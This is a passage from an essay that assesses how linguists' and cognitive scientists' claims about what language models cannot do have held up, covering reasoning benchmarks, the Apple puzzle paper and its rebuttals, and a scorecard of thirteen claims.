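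Futrell and Mahowald think that many objections rest on one argument, the "String Statistics Strawman", which they set out in four steps:

1. A language is a formal system that builds grammatical sentences from structured representations.
2. Language models, like the word-counting models of the 1950s, are statistical and learn from strings of words.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that such statistics can't capture a system of that kind.
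4. So language models don't capture language.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because Chomsky's result concerned a narrow class of machines. Futrell and Mahowald compare the argument to using the Wright brothers' early flights to prove that jets can't cross the Atlantic. They also cite studies in which researchers changed how a network handled grammar by altering its internal representations.

None of this affects Resnik's or Katzir's arguments. They could accept that a network represents phrases and still doubt that it learned or uses them as people do.

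Futrell and Mahowald find an early case of the "As Good As It Gets" assumption, that today's shortcomings are permanent, in Pinker and Prince's critique of the first past-tense network. Pinker and Prince spent many pages on the network's odd way of coding a word as an unordered set of three-sound snippets, a method nobody uses now. The example is a little unfair to them, because they had told Harnad that their predictions covered only networks of that type. But many readers did take their criticism to apply to networks in general.

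The opposite mistake is to attribute every failure to current limitations, because then no result could prove you wrong about the models. Futrell and Mahowald partly guard against this by saying what would count against them. If some structures turned out to be unlearnable from as much language as a child hears, or if no model could be made to develop as children do, they would consider it informative. They don't say how many failed attempts it would take before drawing either conclusion.

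## Claims that language models cannot reason, 2023 to 2026

Psychologists measure reasoning with puzzles, and several gave the same puzzles to language models once the models could follow instructions. These experiments are more informative than the lists of failures that Marcus and Davis published, because people solved the same puzzles and can be compared with the models. Critics then altered the puzzles to find out what the models' successes depended on.

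### Analogies

Reasoning by analogy means noticing a relation in one case and applying it to another. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested whether a late-2022 version of GPT-3 could do this. The main puzzle was a grid of three rows and three columns, filled with digits according to hidden rules, with the last cell blank. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5, and 4 5 followed by a blank, the answer is 6. Harder grids combined up to three rules. The rules came from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a picture test that psychologists use to measure how well people solve unfamiliar problems. The digit version was new, so it can't have been in GPT-3's training data.

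GPT-3 did better on average than 40 university students on every type of grid, although the best student got everything right. It also tended to do worse on the same types of grid as the students (correlation 0.39). Another test used a kind of letter puzzle that Hofstadter invented. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m". GPT-3 again did better than the average student, this time in a group of 57. Webb and colleagues concluded that it could solve a broad range of analogy problems without any training on them.

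Damian Hodel and Jevin West argued in *Response* (2023) that the methods could not establish such an ability. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell altered the puzzles in ways that should not matter to anyone who had grasped the relation. For the grids, they moved the blank to a random cell or replaced the digits with other symbols. The table gives the share of correct answers.

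| | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Using symbols made hardly any difference, but moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by about 33 points. For the letter puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell gave a shuffled alphabet, or an invented one made of symbols, and asked for answers that followed its order. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% of the simplest puzzles right and GPT-4 got 45%. On the hardest, people got 26% and GPT-4 got 20%. The order of the options also affected GPT-4 on a test of analogous stories. In Webb's data, it picked the right story in 16 of 18 problems when that story came first, but in only 11 when it came second.

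Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed the models' errors on analogy problems with shuffled alphabets to counting. Solving these problems requires working out each letter's position in a list, and language models are notoriously bad at that. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used code to look up the positions without being told to, and did about as well as people. Its wrong answers, like people's, often followed a simpler rule that also made sense.

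The code experiment is decent evidence that the shuffled alphabets tested more than analogy, though it used only 120 problems. Trouble with counting is a less convincing explanation for the errors on the grids. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid, yet it did much worse on the problems when the blank wasn't at the end. This may be because an answer at the end is nearly the next thing in the text, which is what these networks learn to predict. Lewis and Mitchell didn't test this explanation, and they left reasoning models and written working for later research.

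GPT-3 solved problems it had never seen, but the ability was fragile in GPT-4 as well. Neither result establishes that the models handle analogies as people do. A correlation of 0.39 between how difficult problems are for people and for models is weak evidence that they use the same method, because a problem with more rules gives any solver more chances to go wrong.

### What other people believe

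Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to keep track of what others know and want. The standard test is a story about a false belief. For example, Sam finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and she can't see inside. When asked what Sam thinks is in the bag, children under about four tend to say popcorn, because they know it's popcorn.

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that the latest GPT-3.5 solved about nine in ten theory-of-mind tasks, matching school-age children. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reported that small changes that kept the principle reversed the results. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a misleading label. When the bag was made transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still expected her to believe the label.

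Ullman argued that scepticism should be the default, and that a few striking failures should count for more than a high average score. This is too strict as a general rule, since adults also get easy questions wrong, but it suits this case because the alteration makes the story easier for anyone who is thinking about what Sam can see. A system that gets the harder version right and the easier one wrong is probably relying on the usual pattern of such stories.

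Kosinski made his test stricter in the version that the journal *PNAS* published in 2024. A model got credit for a task only if it also gave correct answers for control stories in which the character's belief was true, and for reversed copies of every story. The model that had impressed him in early 2023 now solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-olds.

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) tested why language models have trouble with the altered stories by spelling out things that readers normally take for granted, such as that someone who looks at a transparent bag recognises what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, this removes many of the errors. Part of the problem was therefore a lack of common sense about everyday objects rather than about beliefs.

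The largest comparison is *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), in which James Strachan and colleagues gave a set of tests to language models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better on irony and hints. It did badly on stories about a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. Strachan and colleagues attributed this to caution, because GPT-4 would answer that the story didn't make clear whether the speaker knew, but usually chose correctly when asked which was more likely. They wrote new stories as well as using published ones, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 had memorised the answers. *Understanding Large Language Models* still lists memorisation as a concern, and notes that models like GPT-4 pass the original version of one classic test but not always a reworded one.

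### Predicting failures from the training

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used the task language models were trained on to predict where they would fail, whereas most critics found a failure first and then looked for an explanation. That task is autoregression, which means predicting each word from those before it. The paper compared the models to the human body, which is prone to back pain because it evolved from animals that walked on four legs and now walks on two. Language models, too, should have weaknesses that come from their original task now that they are used for others.

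For a language model, the original job is to predict text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues drew two main predictions from this:

- a model will do better on a task that is common on the internet than on a rare one, even if the two are equally difficult
- a model will do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task

The argument about likely answers uses Bayes' rule:

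P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, only one decoded message fits the input, so it shouldn't matter how ordinary that message is as English. But a network estimates the fit imperfectly, which leaves several possible outputs, and it then favours the most ordinary English among them. In one example, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

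The ciphers also tested how much the frequency of a task matters. A shift of 13 places is common because people on web forums use it to hide spoilers. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages correctly for each of these shifts, and less than 3% for every other shift from 1 to 25. Other pairs of tasks followed the same pattern:

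| Common task | GPT-4 | Counterpart | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a shift of 1 | 82% | Undo a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Sort numbers upwards | 82% | Sort them downwards | 80% |

Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the other formula has no particular use. Sorting numbers is a control, because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often. The theory therefore predicts no gap in performance, and there was almost none. The theory did not fit every detail. In the web text that McCoy and colleagues counted, a cipher shift of 13 is by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3.

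*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, reached a compatible result with different tasks, using unusual versions such as arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. The models did better than chance on most of these versions but worse than on the usual ones. They had apparently learned some general skill along with some habits that only worked under the usual conditions.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that some tasks would be harder than others for a language model, and said explicitly that they were not predicting that models couldn't do the harder ones. The theory could therefore be useful for better models too, whereas a claim of impossibility would have failed. A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of o1 and found that most of the gaps between common and rare tasks had vanished.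 On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

But that was partly because the tasks had become too easy. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also still did better when the answer was a likely sentence. On ciphers, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It produced far more reasoning for the second-letter acronyms than for the first-letter ones, though it got nearly all of both right.

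This is what one would expect from a system trained first on text and then on solving problems. The research is probably the best example of cognitive scientists using their own methods to learn something useful about the models, and it did so without assuming anything about what machines can never do. There is less evidence on o1 than on GPT-4, because o1 was expensive to run and the researchers repeated only some of the tasks. OpenAI does not disclose how o1 works, so their explanation of the remaining effect is partly a guess.

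### The Illusion of Thinking

Sceptics next turned to reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested them on four puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise step by step. They had good reason to avoid the usual mathematics tests. People did better on the 2025 edition of one American competition than on the 2024 edition, but the models did worse, which suggests that the older problems had leaked into the models' training data.

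The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has

2ⁿ − 1 moves

so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. The researchers asked for the full list of moves, ran each puzzle 25 times per model, and checked every move with a program. They compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, with versions that answer without long working.

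"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, compared reasoning models with ordinary language models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less working, although they mostly had room for more. Giving the models the algorithm for two of the puzzles didn't help, so they had trouble carrying out the steps as well as finding them. The paper suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

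Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, called Apple's paper "pretty devastating to LLMs". It fitted his old argument that neural networks break down on cases unlike their training examples. He admitted that the argument had "an interesting weakness", since many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but answered that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably. Others went much further. One post with 12 million views said Apple had proved that reasoning models don't reason at all.

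The replies came quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, objected that the models had to write out each move instead of giving the method. Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved. Lawsen (2025) wrote the most detailed reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credits a Claude model with most of the writing.

Lawsen was most clearly right about a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple researchers had marked the models wrong for not finding one.

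Lawsen also considered what happens when a grader accepts no slips. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets T tokens in a row right with probability

p^T

Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle with five disks about 73% of the time, with eight disks about 8% of the time, and with ten disks almost never. On a graph this looks like a collapse, although the model's reasoning hasn't changed.

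The argument about output limits is weaker. Lawsen calculated that the models had room for about 12 disks, but most failed before nine. Lawsen answers that models stop early to save space, and one did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". In a small test, several models also wrote a correct program for 15 disks. But that program appears in many textbooks, so writing it is easier than carrying out its steps, which the Apple researchers had found the models unable to do.

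Some of Apple's results hold up despite these criticisms. Claude failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, but was almost perfect on a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31. It also made its first mistake earlier in the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks than with 10, which a constant error rate doesn't explain. The researchers suggested that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples. *Embers of Autoregression* would lead one to expect that explanation, which implies that the models' ability to reason is uneven rather than limited by a barrier.

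### New puzzles and new mathematics

Later results are hard to reconcile with a fundamental barrier to reasoning. François Chollet, whose doubts about deep learning Marcus had quoted in 2018, designed the ARC tests to measure whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples, each a pair of coloured grids in which the rule turns one into the other. When the second version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025, the best public systems scored below 10%. In February 2026 Google reported a verified 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

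ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, the best model at the launch scored about half a percent. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) gives that model 30.16%. In September GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same day, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026):

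| Software around the model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Standard harness, the same for every company's model | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter harness, with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view | 99.9% |

A harness is the program that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The higher score is still a real result for the whole system, and it is the relevant figure for judging what a company can build around a network.

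Scores in mathematics rose as fast. FrontierMath is a set of problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, and in July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of its fourth and hardest tier. Epoch later dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected fourth tier of 43 problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026), the model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

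Unlike those problems, new theorems have no known answers, and the evidence about them is less settled. On October 6, 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, October 2026). OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, also came from this model. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript says, but that is much less work than checking a proof. The other manuscripts lack this check, and OpenAI says they could contain errors. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that one of the results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the standard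 procedure. That proof should not be counted until mathematicians have checked it.

Even without the manuscripts, the record contradicts the claim that these systems can't solve problems unlike those they trained on. Companies could practise on similar public games, but the foundation scores models on unpublished games, and the scores rose from almost nothing in six months. The record also contradicts the Apple paper's suggestion that reasoning models were near a fundamental limit, although the failures the paper measured in early 2025 models were mostly real.

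High scores don't make the systems reliable. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still needed a person to intervene. A company that lets a model act on its behalf may not notice a bad step in time, whereas a mathematician can throw away a bad proof. The scores also don't settle whether the systems reason as people do. Experiments like McCoy's, which look for systematic differences in what is hard for people and for models, are better suited to that question.

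### A proof that it can't be done and a claim that it has been

Some cognitive scientists have tried to settle the matter without tests. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that building a human-like mind by machine learning would take more computation than anyone could ever have. They don't claim that such a mind is logically impossible.

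In the proof, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer with an ideal learning method and a supply of examples of what people do in various situations. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, noticeably more often than chance would allow. They show that if she could always do this efficiently, she could also efficiently tell whether some short program fits a given source of examples perfectly or no short program does better than guessing. That problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for thousands of problems that most mathematicians think have none. If those mathematicians are right, the engineer can't always find her program efficiently.

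Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the examples are distributed. The decision problem is hard because its examples may come from any source, including sources contrived to hide their pattern. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it may be much easier to learn from than the worst case. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for the fact that real learning systems prefer some patterns to others.

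Nothing in the proof depends on the examples being human, so the same reasoning would suggest that no machine can feasibly learn to transcribe speech, which machines have learned to do. This objection seems to refute the conclusion, though the theorem about the general problem may well be correct.

A February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, reached the opposite conclusion. In it, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argue that AI already has general intelligence by reasonable standards, including Alan Turing's. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of ability. It doesn't require a human way of thinking, perfection or mastery of every task, they say, and they point out that no person is good at everything.

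Marcus rejects the conclusion for his usual reason, that success on familiar problems may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The ARC-AGI-3 scores have weakened that argument since February, but the disagreement is also about what counts as intelligence. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a system would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected such a system in 2050, if one arrives this century at all. Few people would meet that standard in one occupation, let alone all of them, so it is a poor definition of human intelligence, though useful for predicting what happens to jobs. People do meet the commentary's standard, but how much breadth is enough is a matter of judgement. The commentary also sets aside how the systems think,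 which is what most of the psychologists who tested them wanted to know.

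## How the three kinds of claim scored

How broad a system's abilities must be to count as general intelligence is a matter of judgement, but many of the older claims were specific enough to check. The table lists thirteen claims and their status in October 2026.

| Claim | Who made it | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any statistical model must reject "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal alike | Chomsky, 1957 | In principle | Contradicted |
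| Children can't learn grammar without inborn knowledge specific to language | Chomsky and other nativists | Explanatory, resting on an in-principle claim | Undecided |
| Nothing about a neural network makes it systematic, so gaps should be normal | Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988 | Explanatory, with a capability prediction | Partly right |
| Networks like the one of 1986 will fail on the past tense in similar ways | Pinker and Prince, 1988 | Capability | Borne out |
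| Common-sense problems lie outside what deep learning suits | Marcus, 2018 | Capability | Contradicted |
| A system trained only on text can't learn meaning | Bender and Koller, 2020 | In principle | Not testable by performance |
| Completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond any pure language model | Bender and Koller, 2020 | Capability | Contradicted |
| Deep learning may be near diminishing returns | Marcus, 2022 | Capability | Contradicted |
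| Bigger networks alone won't become AGI | Marcus, 2022 | Capability | Undecided |
| Language models refute Chomsky's approach | Piantadosi, 2023 | Explanatory | Partly right |
| Programs like ChatGPT learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones | Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023 | Capability, used to argue about explanation | Partly right |
| Language models are to people as aeroplanes are to birds | Kodner and colleagues, 2023 | Explanatory | Borne out so far |
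| Models do worse on rare tasks and when the right answer is unlikely text | McCoy and colleagues, 2023 | Capability | Borne out |

The capability predictions have the clearest results. The three that failed covered deep learning in general or all systems of a particular kind. Pinker and Prince limited theirs to networks like the one they had criticised, and McCoy and colleagues predicted only that some tasks would be harder than others. Both held up, although the effect McCoy and colleagues predicted was weaker in o1.

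Some of the other entries are debatable. Marcus wrote only that deep learning "may" be near diminishing returns, which strictly speaking no outcome could contradict. But his readers had reason to expect a slowdown, and progress sped up. His forecast about AGI is undecided because developers added reinforcement learning and tools instead of only making networks bigger, so nobody has tested it.

Chomsky's 1957 claim was about "any" statistical model, so Pereira's one counterexample refutes it. On Hao's more charitable reading, the claim covered a much narrower class of learners and was correct. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is rated "partly right" because the same transformer failed almost every "jump" command after ordinary training but almost none after Lake and Baroni's special training. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull's claim is also rated "partly right" because some impossible languages are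 clearly harder than English for transformers to learn, while others are hardly harder at all.

Kodner and colleagues used the comparison with aeroplanes and birds to argue that human language needs a theory of its own. Lappin (2026) supports them in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, a review of recent research. He concludes that the models often perform impressively but tend to handle language differently from people, and that they mostly learn reasoning tasks less efficiently. *Understanding Large Language Models* instead emphasises "striking similarities" to human cognition. Both can be right, since aeroplanes and birds depend on the same physics of lift. Aeroplanes also do fly, so the comparison gives the other side considerable support.

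Piantadosi was right that the models do things formal theories "haven't yet dreamed of", such as keeping a whole discourse coherent. He was also right that a learner with enough text can do without many of the principles linguists had called inborn, though he has not shown that children do without them.

### The missing link

Several of these arguments have the same form:

1. People do a task by means of X.
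2. Networks lack X.
3. So networks will fail at the task.

For Chomsky's followers X was inborn grammar, for Fodor and Pylyshyn it was structured symbols, and for Marcus it was variables. The conclusion follows only if nothing can do the task without X. The fact that people use X is weak evidence for that, just as the fact that birds flap their wings is weak evidence that flight requires flapping.

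If a network does the task after all, either the task didn't require X or the network has X. The critic can accept either conclusion, but each has a drawback.

A critic who is an engineer loses little by accepting that X wasn't needed. Ray Mooney, who directs the AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, told Quanta Magazine that he still doesn't consider the transformer "conceptually the right model" for processing language, but that he hadn't realised a "very conceptually wrong model" could do amazing things with enough data. A nativist loses much more, because the main argument that children have inborn grammar is that they couldn't learn language without it. A nativist who gives up that argument needs direct evidence about children, or patterns across languages like the missing word "gleeb" in Katzir's example. The easier option is to say that inborn grammar is necessary only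 for learners who hear as little as a child does.

If the network has instead acquired X in training, as Tom McCoy thinks possible, linguists could say that their theories described something real enough for a very different learner to find. But they would have to stop objecting that networks are the wrong kind of system, and explain why X must be inborn if a general learner can pick it up from text. They would also need to find X inside the networks, and the evidence there is narrower than the number of studies suggests. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on what transformers know about syntax and found that researchers concentrate too much on English, on one model (Google's BERT, from 2018) and on things that are easy to examine, such as parts of speech and agreement.

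Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers can make this second choice more easily, because they always said that a successful network might be implementing symbols. But if every network that succeeds must have symbols and every network that fails must lack them, their theory can't predict which networks will succeed.

A critic could also drop the first premise and say that people don't use X either. Few critics do this, because X is usually their own theory of people. Lake and Baroni's finding that people are not perfectly systematic gives this position a little support.

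A network's success doesn't settle whether X wasn't needed or the network acquired it, so two reasonable critics can respond to the same model in opposite ways. This fits Hao's view that intellectual means can't end the disputes over grammar and probability or over nature and nurture. But Hao may be too pessimistic, because researchers can look for X inside the networks. Critics who say X wasn't needed should expect them not to find it, and critics who say the networks have acquired X should expect them to find it.

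Enthusiasts sometimes make the same leap in reverse, arguing that because networks do the task without X, people must lack X. That follows only if people do the task the way networks do, which Resnik and others dispute.

### Two scoring errors

A system's good performance doesn't refute an in-principle claim. For example, a chatbot's good advice about bears doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument about meaning.

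Other in-principle claims say that some achievement is impossible, and performance is relevant to those. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) discusses the claim that nobody could acquire a language without innate, language-specific knowledge. A network that acquired one without such knowledge would show one way it could happen, whether or not children do it that way. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, and it should make researchers less confident that innate knowledge is necessary. Raphaël Millière argues that language models can provide such explanations if their training is a plausible model of human development. GPT-4 doesn't meet that condition. Some small networks might, but they haven't clearly learned the hardest rules, so the nativist claim in the table is still undecided.

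Critics make the same error when models fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* objects to the inference that a model which fails certain tasks must lack the ability altogether. That inference is valid only if the ability is all or nothing, but people have cognitive abilities to different degrees. *Understanding Large Language Models* cites Apple's puzzle paper as an example and reads it as concluding that reasoning models don't think, though Apple's paper was more cautious.

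Some dismissals are so vague that nothing a model does could count against them. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call it "Justaism" when someone says that a model is "just" a next-token predictor without specifying which critical capacity it lacks. Bender and Koller, by contrast, said exactly what they thought was missing.

The other error is to excuse a failed prediction by calling it a point of principle afterwards. Bender and Koller's remark about "Three plus five equals" was wrong even if their argument about meaning is right, and Marcus's warning of an early slowdown was wrong even if his forecast about AGI, which is still open, proves correct.

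Writing down the scope of a claim before anyone tests it is the best protection against being accused of retreating later. Pinker and Prince did this in 1988, so that accusation would have been unfair when a network of a different design succeeded thirty years later.

### When a standard moves

A critic who sets a harder test after a model passes the first one may have found a better test. The controls Michal Kosinski added to his theory-of-mind test measured the same ability but left fewer shortcuts. Lewis and Mitchell's grids with the blank moved did the same, and people solved them at least as well as the originals.

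It looks more like evasion when ordinary people would fail the new test, when nobody had mentioned the requirement before, or when the critic won't admit that the model passed the old test. Ordinary people would probably fail the "glart" question, which puzzled even Futrell and Mahowald. Lupyan also objects to judging language models by how well they conform to one theory of language, calling the practice "self-serving and unscientific". He has a point, although such a test is reasonable for finding out whether the theory describes the model.

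Marcus's demand for new picture prompts in 2025 is a mixed case. He had applied the same rule in 2022, and he granted that Alexander had won the bet. But he never said how many characters or odd details the general kind of prompt includes, so he can always ask for more.

Researchers share no agreed standard for intelligence that they could have changed. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), and 62% did not believe that an adequate test of intelligence exists. Tests of generalisation had the most support, at 37%. Chollet's ARC puzzles are tests of this kind, and AI systems' scores on them have since risen sharply. Respondents who chose that option and still don't think these systems are intelligent need to explain what the puzzles miss.

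### Other people's forecasts

Linguists and cognitive scientists were not the only people who expected too little. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems. The best model then scored about 7% on MATH, and the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. Their forecast surprised Steinhardt, who expected less and suspected that the typical researcher in his field expected even less. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022.

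Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, described progress as much faster than predicted. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), first-year results on MATH and on MMLU, a set of exam questions, were far out in the tail of the forecasters' predictions. Progress was slower than expected on only one of the four benchmarks, a test of robustness, which fits Marcus's 2018 complaint that neural networks are easily fooled.

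The same thing happened in a larger tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 to study beliefs about existential risk. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test.

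Researchers who worked on language software also shared some of the sceptics' premises. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 51% thought that solving some important problems would require strong assumptions designed by experts, such as universal grammar or symbolic systems. 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would be clearly inspired by the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, who thought the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't meet that description.

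This record makes it hard to blame the sceptics' errors on ignorance of engineering. They still shouldn't have said "cannot", which rules out an outcome that even a 5% forecast would allow for.

Many optimistic predictions have missed their dates. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and rates it false "in the relevant sense". Another prediction was a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, but the review could point only to 37.2%. A third was that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six months of improvement. The review warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to be optimists, so its list will contain more of their failures. Even so, forecasters mostly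 underestimated test scores, while optimists mostly overestimated how soon the systems would do people's jobs.

The connectionists have the best claim to have predicted the success of large language models. Futrell and Mahowald write that a 1980s connectionist could look at today's models and justifiably say, "see, I knew it could work!" A generative linguist might have said the same if developers had achieved that success by scaling up Minimalist parsers. Harnad was also right about the regular past tense, though he was not defending any particular network.

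But it is easier to expect that networks could eventually learn language than to predict when they would, or which ones. Tom McCoy, who has spent years studying what networks learn about grammar, told Quanta Magazine that his research team dismissed transformers in the summer of 2017 as "clearly just a flash in the pan". Tal Linzen said that five or ten years earlier he would never have thought a language model could follow a typed instruction.

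### Who gets quoted

The best-known critics are not a representative sample of their fields. Journalists look for people with strong views, and those people write essays that others quote. Emily Bender told Quanta Magazine that she counted only five workdays without media contact between January and June of 2023. Liam Dugan, then a second-year doctoral student, gave interviews about the future of AI and wondered why anyone was asking him. Michael and colleagues ran their survey partly because they thought prominent and controversial voices distort researchers' picture of their own field.

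Højer and colleagues provide the closest thing to a survey of cognitive scientists. They asked whether current systems based on language models are intelligent, and 29% of all respondents agreed. About 45% of cognitive scientists agreed, one of the highest shares for any field, though anyone who had read only Marcus and Chomsky would probably have expected them to be among the most sceptical. About 27% of people who gave their area as AI agreed, as did about 14% of computational linguists. Among students the share was 56%, compared with 23% among senior researchers.

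The percentages are rough because respondents chose to take part, most were academics in Europe or North America, and some fields had very few. Whether a model is intelligent is also a different question from whether it can learn grammar or mean anything. Respondents judged which living things and machines on a list were intelligent, and language models ranked between ants and amoebas. No comparable survey of linguists alone seems to exist.

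The thirteen claims in the table have the same selection bias. They are there because people published them, argued about them and stated them clearly enough to check. A linguist who thought in 2019 that language models would probably do quite well had little reason to write an article saying so, so the share of contradicted claims doesn't measure how often linguists were wrong.

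## What the record means for cognitive scientists' views on AI risk

Several people who made the claims in the table also have well-known opinions about how dangerous AI is, but these can't be inferred from their views on what language models can do. Gary Marcus considers the models unreliable and wants strict regulation. Emily Bender considers them mindless and thinks that talk of human extinction distracts from harm happening now. Geoffrey Hinton, who has a degree in psychology and backed neural networks when few others did, thinks AI may wipe out humanity.

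### What they think about the danger

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter, signed by Marcus, asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes one of the letter's questions: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" In an April TED talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, Marcus (2023) called for a global nonprofit body to regulate AI. In May, sitting beside Sam Altman at a Senate hearing, he argued for a national or international agency, as TerraDaily reported.

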